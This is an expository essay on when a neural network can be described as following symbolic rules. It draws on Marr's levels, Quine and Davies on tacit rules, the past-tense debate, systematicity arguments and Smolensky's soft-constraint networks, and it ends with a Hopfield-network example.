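# When a neural network can be described as carrying out symbolic operations, and when that description is worth seeking

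## One network described by units and weights, or by rules

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by multiplying, adding and applying a simple nonlinear function, layer after layer. Most of the numbers it multiplies by come from training on examples, not from a programmer. A symbolic description of a network describes the same activity as rules combining discrete items, such as words, digits or the values "true" and "false". Such a description can fit even when nobody put any rules into the network.

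The two vocabularies come from rival theories of the mind, whose history Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) trace in *Connectionism and the Mind*. By the 1970s, most cognitive scientists held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, which a system stores in memory, retrieves and transforms according to rules, much as a child does sums by learning what "+" requires her to do with the numerals on either side. Connectionism, the network approach that revived in the 1980s, instead proposed units that excite and inhibit one another, without stored symbols or rules for manipulating them.

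In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model neuron that was either on or off. A single inhibitory input forced it off; otherwise it came on if the sum of its excitatory inputs passed a threshold. McCulloch and Pitts showed how to wire such units together to perform the logical operations *and*, *or* and *not*. Describing those circuits as sums and thresholds is correct, and so is describing them as logic. But McCulloch and Pitts designed their circuits to perform logic, whereas nobody knows in advance whether a trained network does.

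### The terms

A *unit* holds one number, called its *activation*, which depends on the network's input. The activations of a layer, listed in order, form a *vector*. The programmer decides what the numbers in the input layer stand for. In an example from Marcus (2003), one input unit stands for furriness, and the programmer turns it off by setting its activation to 0. Each connection between two units has a *weight*, a number that fixes how strongly the first unit affects the second. To compute the receiving unit's activation, the program multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, adds the products and passes the total through a function. One or more *hidden layers* lie between the input and the output, and nobody has assigned meanings to their activations.

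*Training* sets the weights. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built on McCulloch and Pitts with a procedure that shows the network a pattern and checks each output unit. If the unit stayed off when it should have come on, the procedure raises the weight from each active input. If it came on when it should have stayed off, the procedure lowers those weights. If it was right, the weights stay the same. Present-day training does something similar, using calculus to adjust the weights across many layers at once.

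A *symbol* is a discrete item that keeps its identity wherever it occurs and that rules can combine with others. "Cats" is the same word in "cats chase dogs" and in "dogs chase cats". A *rule* applies to every symbol of a given kind, so "to form the past tense of a regular verb, add -ed" applies even to a newly coined verb. French and Thomas (2015) recall that connectionists agreed almost universally that explicit rules of this sort were unnecessary. That left open whether their networks might behave as if they contained such rules.

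### Two units that compare two numbers

Take a fragment of a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. The first hidden unit has a weight of 1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂, and the second has the reverse. Both use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this pair as a component of a somewhat larger network with hand-set weights. Three inputs are enough to show how the network behaves.

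| Input (x₁, x₂) | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can also describe the two units as checking whether the inputs are equal. For any pair of numbers, the inputs are equal exactly when h₁ and h₂ match. When x₁ and x₂ differ, one subtraction gives a positive number and the other a negative one. ReLU keeps the positive number and turns the negative one into 0, so the activations differ. When x₁ and x₂ are the same, both subtractions give 0, so the activations match.

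The second description is shorter but leaves out information. The input (5, 2) produces activations of 3 and 0, (1, 0) produces 1 and 0, and (0, 1) produces 0 and 1. A later layer could use these activations to compute which number in the pair was larger and by how much, but "not equal" describes all three inputs the same way.

The two descriptions also differ in whether they can be read directly from the program. The description by units and weights is explicit because it repeats what the program contains, which is the weights 1, −1, −1 and 1 and an instruction to apply ReLU. The equality rule is an *implicit rule*, meaning that it describes what the network does but is not written anywhere in the network. No line of the program tests for equality, and no unit stores the sentence "if the inputs match, answer yes". A conventional program with the line "if x1 == x2" would give the same answers,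 but it would contain the rule explicitly. Whether the network *follows* the rule depends on which of several senses of "follows" is meant.

Training can also produce equality detectors. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) reports experiments on ReLU networks that learned from examples to judge whether two inputs were the same. However, as Geiger and colleagues point out, training tends to spread information over shared and overlapping sets of units, so a search through a trained network will probably not find a neat pair like h₁ and h₂.

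In 1988 Paul Smolensky, one of connectionism's main theorists, proposed that researchers analyse networks at a higher level, and so "amalgamate, so to speak, the subsymbols into symbols". "Subsymbols" was his word for the finer numerical pieces from which symbols might come. *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* quotes the passage and suggests trying this analysis on a network that handles an unambiguously symbolic problem, but warns that it is easier to recommend than to carry out.

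### Marr's three levels

The vision researcher David Marr introduced terms for identifying what kind of claim each description is. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, he uses the example of a supermarket cash register.

Marr described a cash register at three levels, which he called computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation. The first covers what the register computes and why. It adds because shoppers expect a bill to meet four conditions, which together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. The second covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes to add them, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The third covers the hardware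 that carries out those steps. A child with a pencil may use the same procedure as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by more or less the standard algorithm. He thought that each level constrained the others only loosely.

The network with two hidden units computes whether its inputs are equal. It subtracts each input from the other, sets negative results to 0 and compares the two values. Another network might compute the same thing by squaring the difference and testing whether the result is 0. So "it checks for equality" can be a claim about what a network computes or about the procedure it uses. Correct answers support only the first claim, and the second needs much more evidence.

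It is less obvious which of Marr's levels units and weights belong to. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), discussing a program that learned to play Atari games, places the network's architecture at the level of implementation, below the learning algorithm. That makes sense if learning is the topic. But the equations for h₁ and h₂ are also abstract. They can be computed on a laptop, on a graphics chip or on paper, and a chip designer would see them as an algorithm. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) partly resolve this by insisting that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not of organisation, which means they sort questions about a system rather than sorting its parts by size. One person can then use the equations to answer "by what procedure?" and another can use the same equations to answer "realised in what?"

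Pillow (2024) thinks Marr's three levels have proved less useful than people hoped, and argues that Marr favoured the top level at the expense of the other two. This criticism matters for trained networks because the top level is often the easy part. The builders of a network that predicts the next word know that this is its task, but they don't know the procedure it uses. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) keep all three levels in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, and use them to match techniques from cognitive science to questions about language models.

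### "Neuron" is a description too

It is tempting to think of units and weights as what is really there, and of rules as a gloss that people add afterwards. But "unit", and still more "neuron", is already partly a gloss. A program would normally store the equality detector like this:

h = ReLU(Wx), where W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

The machine multiplies a vector by a matrix W and sets negative results to 0. "The first hidden unit" is a name for the top row of W together with the number that row produces.

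*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the biological name misled researchers. They pictured each row of weights as a set of artificial dendrites and the resulting number as a signal travelling down an artificial axon. Because biological neurons are objects that researchers can measure and manipulate, they assumed by analogy that artificial neurons were objects too. The analogy is poor in any case, since simulating one biological neuron can take 1,000 artificial ones. A footnote in *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) also acknowledges, more mildly, that the comparison with biology no longer holds but the name has stuck. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) defines networks and learning without referring to neurons. It defines a network as a chain of affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add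 a constant) and fixed nonlinear functions, and learning as an optimisation problem over the parameters.

ReLU acts on each entry of the hidden vector separately, so dividing the vector into those entries is not arbitrary. But the entries are not necessarily the best variables for an explanation. The sum of the two hidden activations, h₁ + h₂, is |x₁ − x₂|, the size of the gap between the inputs, and their difference, h₁ − h₂, is x₁ − x₂. Together the sum and the difference carry exactly the same information as h₁ and h₂, though neither is a single unit's activation. The sum is more convenient for studying equality, because it is 0 exactly when the inputs match. The description by units is therefore a choice of level, like the description by rules, and is not automatically the true one.

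### Why the equations may not be enough

A neural network's program is already a complete description of it in numbers. In 1972 the neurophysiologist Horace Barlow argued forcefully against looking for a further description of brains, in a passage Marr quotes at length. Barlow held that an account of how each nerve cell influences the others is complete enough for understanding what the nervous system does, because there is nothing else in there "looking at" the cells. The argument carries over easily to networks, because only the arithmetic produces the output.

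Marr had believed this himself and had based a theory of the cerebellum on it. He was disappointed that the theory, even if correct, did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. Similarly, physiologists had found cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but this did not enable anyone to build a hand detector. He compared the brain to gas in a bottle. Physicists describe the gas's temperature and pressure without writing an equation for every particle, and they make sure this description agrees with the account of the particles. The description does not imply that the bottle contains anything besides particles. Barlow can therefore be right about what the brain contains but wrong about what an explanation of it must include.

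Artificial networks raise the same problem. Suppose a trained network answers correctly 95% of the time, and someone asks how it works. Its accuracy is not enough to tell them, because two networks may reach the same score by different procedures. The weights determine the procedure, but listing them does not make it understandable.

Alexander and Mozer argued in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* that describing weights in symbolic terms is crucial for explaining a network's behaviour, and that in some domains it may also help the network generalise. Their method uses *weight templates*, regions of possible weights that each correspond to one symbolic expression. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit receives two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and comes on when their weighted sum exceeds 1.5. With weights of 0.9 and 1.1, or 1.2 and 0.8, it comes on only if both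 inputs are 1, so both pairs of weights lie in the region for "A and B". The procedure looks for the template that best matches a unit's actual weights.

Large language models present the same difficulty at a much greater scale. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers still understand little about how these models arrive at their solutions, and that existing methods only partly explain fairly simple processes. Some linguists and cognitive scientists have concluded that researchers should build smaller, interpretable models. Researchers can often record and alter nearly any activity in an artificial network, limited mainly by computing costs, but this access has not been enough to explain how the large models work. Geiger and colleagues imagine a science of the mind in which one could record and alter any neural activity at will, and observe that many writers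 since the 1970s have expected good explanations to remain far off even then.

Anyone can read the equality detector's rule off its equations in a minute, but more than one rule fits its behavior on inputs of 0 and 1. Both "the inputs are equal" and "the inputs differ by less than a half" match the activations in the table. An input such as (0.2, 0.4) separates them. The hidden activations are 0 and 0.2, which do not match, so the first description is right and the second is wrong. In a network with millions of units, nobody can settle such questions by eye, and many descriptions may fit whatever cases someone happened to try. We therefore need to know when a description in symbols and rules is legitimate, and when it is worth the work of finding it, given that the program already contains the equations.

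## Fitting a rule, embodying it, and storing it as a statement

A network can follow rule R in three senses. It may only fit the rule, meaning that its outputs agree with R. It may embody the rule, meaning that the causes inside it are organised the way R describes. Or it may store the rule, meaning that it contains a statement of R and uses it.

The program with the line "if x1 == x2" stores the equality rule, but the hidden units h₁ and h₂ do not. The answers alone show only that both systems fit the rule. Calling a rule *implicit* doesn't specify whether a network embodies it or merely fits it.

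### Two grammars for the same sentences

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools. The boys at one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the boys at the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what all the boys say, but each guides only the boys who studied it. Quine counted a rule as guiding people only if they know it and can state it. On that view, no grammar guides native speakers, apart from the few rules they remember from school.

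Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted something in between. They held that native speakers have one particular grammar implicitly in mind, and that a linguist who writes down a different grammar is wrong, even if both grammars allow the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help, because the linguists don't yet know what the question means.

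Speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed can't separate the two grammars, but Quine allowed that other dispositions might, such as a readiness to accept some transformations of a sentence and not others. If speakers often replaced BC with a single word but never did this with AB, for instance, that would be a reason to prefer the second grammar. He complained that Chomsky's side had not said clearly enough what would count as evidence.

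### One cause behind many outputs

The philosopher Martin Davies offered an account of this middle ground, building on an example from Gareth Evans. The example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences like "John is bald". One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both give the same answer when asked what any of the sentences means.

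The difference shows when a speaker forgets or learns something. If the phrasebook speaker forgets an entry, the other 99 are unaffected. If the second speaker forgets what "bald" means, they lose ten sentences at once, one for each name. Learning a new name immediately gives the second speaker ten new sentences, which the phrasebook speaker would have to memorise one by one.

For Davies, a person tacitly knows a rule when a single inner state is a common cause of all the outputs that the rule covers. The causes inside the person then have the same structure as the derivations in the theory. The person doesn't need to be able to state the rule or even have the concepts it uses. This largely meets Quine's demand, because two equivalent grammars now differ in the causal structure they attribute to a speaker, and we can look for that difference in what the speaker loses, gains or revises together.

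Taken strictly, the condition is hard for a neural network to meet. Training tends to spread information out, so the weights that matter most for one input may matter less for another. If no single component lies behind all the outputs, the condition puts a trained network in the same class as the phrasebook, which seems wrong for a network that handles new inputs well. Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, and philosophers now disagree about whether large language models do. One way to loosen the condition is to let the common cause be a pattern spread across many units, provided that changing the pattern changes all the relevant outputs together.

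### What it takes to store a rule

A system can contain information that is hard for it to access. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, made access the main test of whether information is explicit. According to Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, Kirsh cared about how quickly a system can access and use a piece of information. He doubted that explicit information in the mind has all the properties of printed words, which people tend to take as their model. Printed words have a definite place on the page, keep their meaning when moved, mean something definite, and can be understood without further work by anyone who reads the language.

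Kirsh replaced the four properties of printed words with conditions about use, which Steiner lists:

- The system can easily separate one symbol from another.
- It is trivial to identify which symbol each one is and what it means.
- The system can read a symbol in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the size of the problem, and the symbol fits within its span of attention.
- What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time.

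By this standard the numeral "5" is a more explicit way to store a number than "the fifth root of 3125", which requires a calculation. Explicitness is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends partly on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of 5 gets the number immediately from either expression.

Other philosophers went further and dropped the requirement for a distinct physical item, so knowledge spread across a network's weights could count as explicit if the network could easily use it. Steiner objects that this confuses having information with being able to access it. By his definition, a system represents something explicitly when a distinct structure in it has the function of carrying that content at that moment. Two such structures may share some of their units, but not all. A rule blended into the same weights as many other things doesn't meet this definition,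 however useful the rule is.

A stored rule also needs a mechanism to read it. If that mechanism needed another stored rule to read the first, it would need a third to read the second, and so on without end. Steiner notes that even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the philosophers keenest on explicit mental symbols, accepted that some rules must be built into the machinery. So a system that stores rules must also embody some.

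### Planets, tables, calculators and reciters

A planet fits Kepler's laws very closely. It moves in an ellipse, and the line joining it to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Nothing in the planet measures these areas, which are equal because gravity always pulls the planet towards the Sun. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* compares crediting a soap bubble with calculus to praising someone who has fallen over for mastering gravity. Quine similarly held that falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies only in the sense of fitting it.

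The planet is some trouble for the idea of a common cause, since gravity is a common cause of every position it takes. Davies's account still excludes the planet, because he was concerned with processes whose inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences do, and a planet's positions don't. A network's inputs and outputs usually do stand for something, because its builders decided what they mean.

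A machine that adds any two numbers from 0 to 99, digit by digit, gives the same answers as a table that lists all 10,000 possible sums. If a fault stops the machine carrying from the units to the tens, 4,500 of its answers will be wrong, each by exactly 10, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to 10 or more. A misprint in the table makes only one answer wrong. The table fits addition and explicitly stores 10,000 facts about it, but it neither stores nor embodies a rule for adding. In 1981 Ned Block used a vastly larger table, listing sensible replies for every possible conversation up to a certain length, to argue that a machine could converse well without being intelligent.

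A calculator that adds by its wiring alone embodies a procedure without storing it. If its processor reads the steps from memory, it stores the procedure too. If its circuits work in binary, the calculator does not embody the procedure of adding the units and carrying the tens, even though every answer it displays fits that procedure.

People can also store a rule without being guided by it. A student of English may correctly recite that verbs take an *-s* after "she", and then say "she go". A native speaker may recite the same rule and speak perfectly, but only because she learned to speak years before anyone taught her the rule. The memorized sentence doesn't produce the speech in either case. Being able to state a rule is therefore not enough for it to guide someone, and an account of guidance has to rely heavily on Quine's other remark, that guiding "is a matter of cause and effect".

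### A network that learned the past tense

A long dispute about English verbs involved the same ambiguity. Young children first use irregular past forms correctly, later make mistakes such as "taked" and "tooked", and eventually return to the correct forms (Werner, 2004, lecture notes). The mistakes look like evidence of a rule, since children don't hear adults say "taked".

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On learning the past tenses of English verbs*, built a network to show that the past-tense pattern could arise without an explicit rule. They contrasted their approach with what they called a perhaps extreme view, on which the mind stores the rules of language as explicit propositions and uses them to speak and understand. On this view, the only reason speakers can't report the propositions is that they are inaccessible inside a specialised subsystem. Rumelhart and McClelland still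 agreed that systems of rules are useful for describing what people will and won't say.

Their network received the sound of a verb stem and produced the sound of its past tense. A fixed first stage broke the stem into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the start and end of the word as sounds. "Walk" became *start-w-aw*, *w-aw-k* and *aw-k-end*. Marcus describes each input unit as standing for one such group, but he admits that this is a slight simplification, because the units actually stood for combinations of features, such as a stop consonant followed by a vowel and another stop. Each of the 460 input units was connected directly to each of the 460 output units, with no hidden layer, which makes 211,600 weights. A fixed final stage then looked for the string of sounds that best matched the active output units.

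Rumelhart and McClelland trained the weights with Rosenblatt's procedure, first on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on those ten plus 410 others, most of them regular. The three-sound code largely determined how training on one verb affected others, so a weight change that helped with "walk" also helped with "talk". Marcus points out that a network encoding "cat" by its sounds will tend to treat it like "cab" and "chat", while one encoding its meaning will tend to treat it like "dog".

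Soon after training began on the second batch of verbs, the network went through a period of adding *-ed* to irregular verbs it had earlier got right. By the end, it reproduced the verbs it had trained on almost perfectly. On 86 unfamiliar verbs, it got more than 90% of the output features right, but it gave the wrong word or none for about a third of the regular ones. For example, it gave "squakt" for "squat" and "membled" for "mail".

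"Membled" is an odd past tense of "mail" for a system that works by adding *-ed*. The rule keeps the stem and adds an ending to it, so a person who misapplied it might choose the wrong ending but would be unlikely to change the stem. The network had no operation for copying a stem. It had to learn from examples that a *k* in the stem usually goes with a *k* in the past tense, and something similar for every other sound.

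### Pinker and Prince's reply

In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a critique of the model. Some of their objections concerned what the network could represent. Because it received only sounds, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although people say "rang" and "wrung". It could also learn to reverse words as easily as to leave them unchanged, though no human language forms a tense by reversing verbs.

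They also argued that the childlike mistakes came from the training schedule. When the second batch of verbs arrived, the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to about 80%, and the network began to over-apply *-ed* in response. Children's experience of English contains no comparable jump, so their mistakes must have a different cause. This was a strong objection because the network's match to the children's curve had been among the main reasons to take it seriously as a model of children.

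In an online exchange that September, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that defenders of such networks had two options. They could study networks of this particular design, which make definite predictions about some things and fail on others, or they could appeal to a much wider class of networks that can compute anything but explain nothing until someone specifies which rules they implement. Pinker and Prince also denied ever claiming that such a network could not, in principle, learn the past-tense rule. They wanted to know which theory is true of people, and thought that only research into what people learn, and how, could answer that. The past tense became one of the main test cases in a larger dispute over whether networks need symbols at all.

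### What "add -ed" claims about the network

The rule "add *-ed*" roughly fits the behavior of the 1986 network. It correctly predicts the network's output for most regular verbs, but not for "mail". But the network does not store the rule as a statement. No unit or weight contains one, and nothing in the network could read one.

A better question is whether the network embodied the rule. It would have done so if one part kept the stem intact, whatever the stem was, and another supplied the ending for every regular verb. The errors are strong evidence against the first condition, but the second is less clear. Each output unit for a final *d* received signals from every input unit, so the pushes towards *-ed* for "walk" and "mail" came through partly different weights. That resembles the phrasebook more than the rule. But training could also have lowered the thresholds of those output units,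 which would have pushed every verb towards *-ed* and so acted as a common cause. To settle this, one could raise the thresholds again and check whether regular verbs lost their endings together but kept their stems.

Researchers can't examine a child's internal workings this way, so they look for indirect signs. McClelland and Patterson reason that if a rule applies equally to every verb stem, children should acquire it suddenly, and neither the sound nor the meaning of a verb should affect its use. They argue that researchers instead observe gradual learning and sensitivity to both sound and meaning. *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, from Pinker's side of the dispute, reports the opposite for sound. People added *-ed* to the invented verb "ploamph" as reliably as to the ordinary-sounding "plip", and rated the results no worse once the study accounted for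 the oddness of the stem itself. By contrast, the 1986 network's tendency to add *-ed* varied strongly with how similar a new verb was to the verbs it had been trained on.

The "ploamph" result is good evidence against that network as a model of people. It is weaker evidence that people embody a rule, because a better network might treat "plip" and "ploamph" alike without one. Gradual learning doesn't prove that people lack a rule either, because a child might acquire one early and take years to learn when irregular forms should block it.

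Competitions over accuracy settled even less. Ling's *Predicting Irregular Past Tenses* argued that networks without symbols fail on regular verbs, and presented a symbolic program for the task. The program predicted the past tenses of new verbs better than the networks of the time, but a differently designed network later did better still. Neither result showed how speakers produce past tenses. After 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was not clear who had won the debate, though they found that the network's core ideas had spread widely through the study of language.

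### Why outputs are not enough

People who describe a network's hidden activity in symbolic terms are usually claiming that the network embodies a rule. They rarely mean that it stores the rule as a statement, since nobody expects to find a sentence written in the weights. If they meant only that the outputs fit the rule, they would have no reason to look at the hidden layers. The claim that a hidden layer computes whether two inputs match, and that later layers use the result, is causal. It implies that changing the layer's activity from the pattern for "same" to the pattern for "different" would change the network's answer.

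Outputs alone can't establish this. One problem is that nobody can test every input, and the next one might break the rule. But even checking all 10,000 sums would not distinguish the adding machine from the table. Outputs can still refute a claim about what is inside, as "membled" did. Response times and patterns of error can make one procedure more plausible than another, if we already have some idea of how each would be built and how it would fail.

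Researchers can test an artificial network more directly. The carrying fault distinguished the machine from the table at once because it changed something inside the machine, and the wrong answers followed the pattern expected from the carrying procedure. Researchers can deliberately make such a change in a trained network by overwriting part of its activity, then compare the new answers with those of the proposed rule. They have also developed formal versions of this test.

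## Whether the symbols are dispensable, exact or approximate

Even when an intervention supports a rule, the rule may describe what happens inside the network only approximately, and a theory of the network may not need it. Connectionists and their critics argued about both points in the 1980s, mostly in relation to the human mind, and split into three camps.

Eliminativists hold that symbols can be dropped from the theory, because units, weights and training explain a network's behaviour and rules at best summarise it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites the past-tense paper by Rumelhart and McClelland for this view, although they accepted that rules were useful for describing speech. Implementationalists hold that a network can match human thought only by carrying out the operations of a symbol system exactly, as a computer's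 circuits carry out a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for this in 1988, and Gary Marcus later defended a version of it. Limitivists hold that a network approaches a symbol system under ideal conditions but never exactly becomes one. Smolensky took this position in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988).

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has three premises.

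1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
2. Structured symbols explain this. The same parts and the same rule produce both thoughts, so whoever has what one thought requires also has what the other requires.
3. A network either implements such a symbol system or leaves systematicity unexplained.

They concluded that connectionism is either a theory of the mind's hardware, which psychologists can mostly ignore, or a wrong theory of thought.

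Critics of the first premise reply that people are less systematic than it implies. As Griffiths and colleagues note, people judge the logic of an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they get lost in sentences with several nested clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn can attribute much of this to limited memory and attention, and it would still be very odd to meet someone who understood "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs." But if people are only mostly systematic, a mostly systematic network may be a good enough theory of them.

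The trouble with the second premise is that symbol systems don't have to be systematic either. A programmer could write a grammar in which "dogs" can only be a subject and "cats" only an object. It would use symbols and rules but accept only one of the two sentences. To explain systematicity, a symbolic theory has to add that any noun can fill either position. Defenders can answer that one short rule for all nouns is the natural choice in a symbol system, whereas nothing about a network makes it natural to treat all nouns alike.

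Marcus illustrated the third premise by training a network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he then gave it 1111, it produced 1110. The output unit for the last digit had never needed to turn on during training, and what the other output units had learned about copying did not carry over to it. A network with a built-in operation for copying any digit would copy 1111 correctly, but Marcus would count that as an operation on a variable, and so as part of a symbol system.

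### Coffee in a cup

Smolensky rejected the third premise. He thought the argument worked only against networks that give each concept its own unit. In such a network, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" activate the same three units, so nothing distinguishes them. In the networks he had in mind, a concept is a pattern across many units, and he argued that these patterns have parts.

Smolensky took his example from Pylyshyn, who had suggested in a 1984 debate that one could find a network's pattern for coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. A few of the features Smolensky listed are enough to show the result.

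| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column stands only for coffee in a cup. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee would leave a different pattern, with no porcelain in it. The feature "brown liquid touching porcelain" also belongs to the coffee and the cup jointly. So the parts are approximate and change with their surroundings, unlike the word "coffee", which is the same in every phrase. Smolensky argued that the various coffee patterns are similar enough to have similar effects, and that this similarity serves much the same function in a network as the identical word does in a symbol system.

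In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that parts of this kind explain nothing. The word "coffee" is present in the written phrase "cup with coffee" and can have effects, but when a network adds two vectors, only the sum is present. The vector (3, 5) is the sum of (1, 4) and (2, 1), but it is also the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 5), and nothing in the vector shows which pair was added. Fodor and McLaughlin also thought that building a network that happened to be systematic was not enough. Since one could just as easily build an unsystematic network, they argued, connectionists had to explain why human minds are always systematic.

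The first complaint is weaker than it looks. A component of a sum can have effects without being a separate item, because the weights into a later layer may respond to that component and ignore the rest. Researchers can test this by changing the component, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that such changes alter language models' answers in the expected ways. The second complaint has held up better. Some networks are systematic, but Marcus's copying network shows that they don't have to be.

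### Soft constraints below, hard laws above

Smolensky's own proposal concerned intuition, by which he meant whatever produces perception, fluent speech and skilled judgement. He proposed that only a description of the units and their connections could be complete, formal and precise. A description in terms of concepts and rules would have to leave something out, stay informal or hold only approximately. He treated conscious rule-following separately, as when a novice works through memorised instructions, and thought a symbolic account could describe it fairly precisely.

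On this view, each connection is a *soft constraint*. A positive weight from one unit to another means that if the first is on, the second should be on too, and the size of the weight is the strength of the constraint. Unlike a hard rule, a soft constraint has no consequences by itself, because other constraints can outweigh it.

Riley and Smolensky built a network that answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance goes up. Some units represent whether each quantity has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each of the other units represents a combination of changes that the laws of circuits permit. One of these laws is Ohm's law, under which voltage equals current times resistance. Each of these three quantities can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, and the law permits 13 of them. For instance, voltage cannot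 fall when current and resistance both rise. No single unit represents the law, which is spread over the units for the permitted combinations.

When someone enters a question, the units change their values hundreds of times, partly at random, and the randomness gradually falls to zero. The network tends towards states with high *harmony*, Smolensky's measure of how well a state satisfies all the constraints together. The small changes add up to a few larger steps, which occur in essentially the same order as the inferences of a symbolic program for the task. If the question is well posed and time is unlimited, the network provably ends in the state with the highest harmony, which is the correct answer.

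Under those ideal conditions, the network's answers always obey Ohm's law. Smolensky called this the network's *competence*, borrowing the linguists' term for what speakers could do with unlimited memory and time. Its *performance*, which is what it actually does, can differ. With too little time, it sometimes stops at a wrong answer. With contradictory information, it settles into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible, and it "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to", as Smolensky put it. In standard logic, by contrast, anything follows from a contradiction.

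This example clearly shows that soft constraints can produce behaviour that hard laws describe. But the network's knowledge of circuits was built in rather than learned, so the example doesn't show whether trained networks work this way.

### Newton's laws as an approximation

Smolensky compared symbolic descriptions to Newton's laws, which are approximate but still explain a great deal. Newton's mechanics gives every object a definite position and speed, but in quantum mechanics, the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less definite its speed becomes. For a 150-gram ball located to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the unavoidable uncertainty in speed is less than 10⁻²⁷ metres per second, which is too small to matter. For an electron located to within the width of an atom, it is nearly 600 kilometres per second, which is too large for Newton's description to be useful.

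If quantum mechanics is right, Newton's laws are strictly false. Engineers still use them to explain bridges, and quantum mechanics shows why that works and where it stops working. Smolensky called this relation *refinement* and distinguished it from implementation. A correct implementation of the programming language Lisp runs every Lisp program exactly as written, but Newton's laws only approximate what quantum mechanics predicts. He also listed conditions that should make a symbolic description of a network more accurate, including more units or stronger connections, more time to settle or to learn, and less overlap between stored patterns.

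Commentators disagreed about the article's position. David Touretzky read it as eliminativist, while Hanson read it as strongly implementationalist. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine argued that no position lies between these two, because symbols either help to explain the behaviour, in which case the network implements them, or they don't. Smolensky answered that Newton's laws help to explain the behaviour of objects that do not obey them exactly. Stephen Stich thought symbols were more like caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat was made of. Smolensky replied that scientists had given up caloric but kept thermodynamics, and understood it better than before.

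The comparison with physics shows that limitivism is coherent, which is all Smolensky wanted from it, but not that it is true of any particular network. Physicists can derive Newton's laws as a limiting case of the more accurate theory. Smolensky could do something similar for the circuit network, but a large trained network would need its own derivation.

### A network that matches a logic exactly

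Some networks match a logic exactly, in a restricted sense. In a Hopfield network, every connection has the same weight in both directions. In the simplest version, each unit is either 1 or −1, and the units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total weighted input. The network's *energy* is the negative of a sum over its connections, where each connection contributes its weight times the activations of the two units it connects. No update raises the energy.

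We can also read each connection as a default, a rule that holds unless something more important overrides it. For example, a network might have three units for "bird", "flies" and "penguin", with a weight of 1 between "bird" and "flies" and −2 between "penguin" and "flies". The first weight corresponds to the crude default that something is a bird if and only if it flies, with an importance of 1. The second corresponds to the default that something is a penguin if and only if it does not fly, with an importance of 2. With "bird" held at 1, we can compare the four possible states of the other two units.

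| Flies | Penguin | Importance of broken defaults | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

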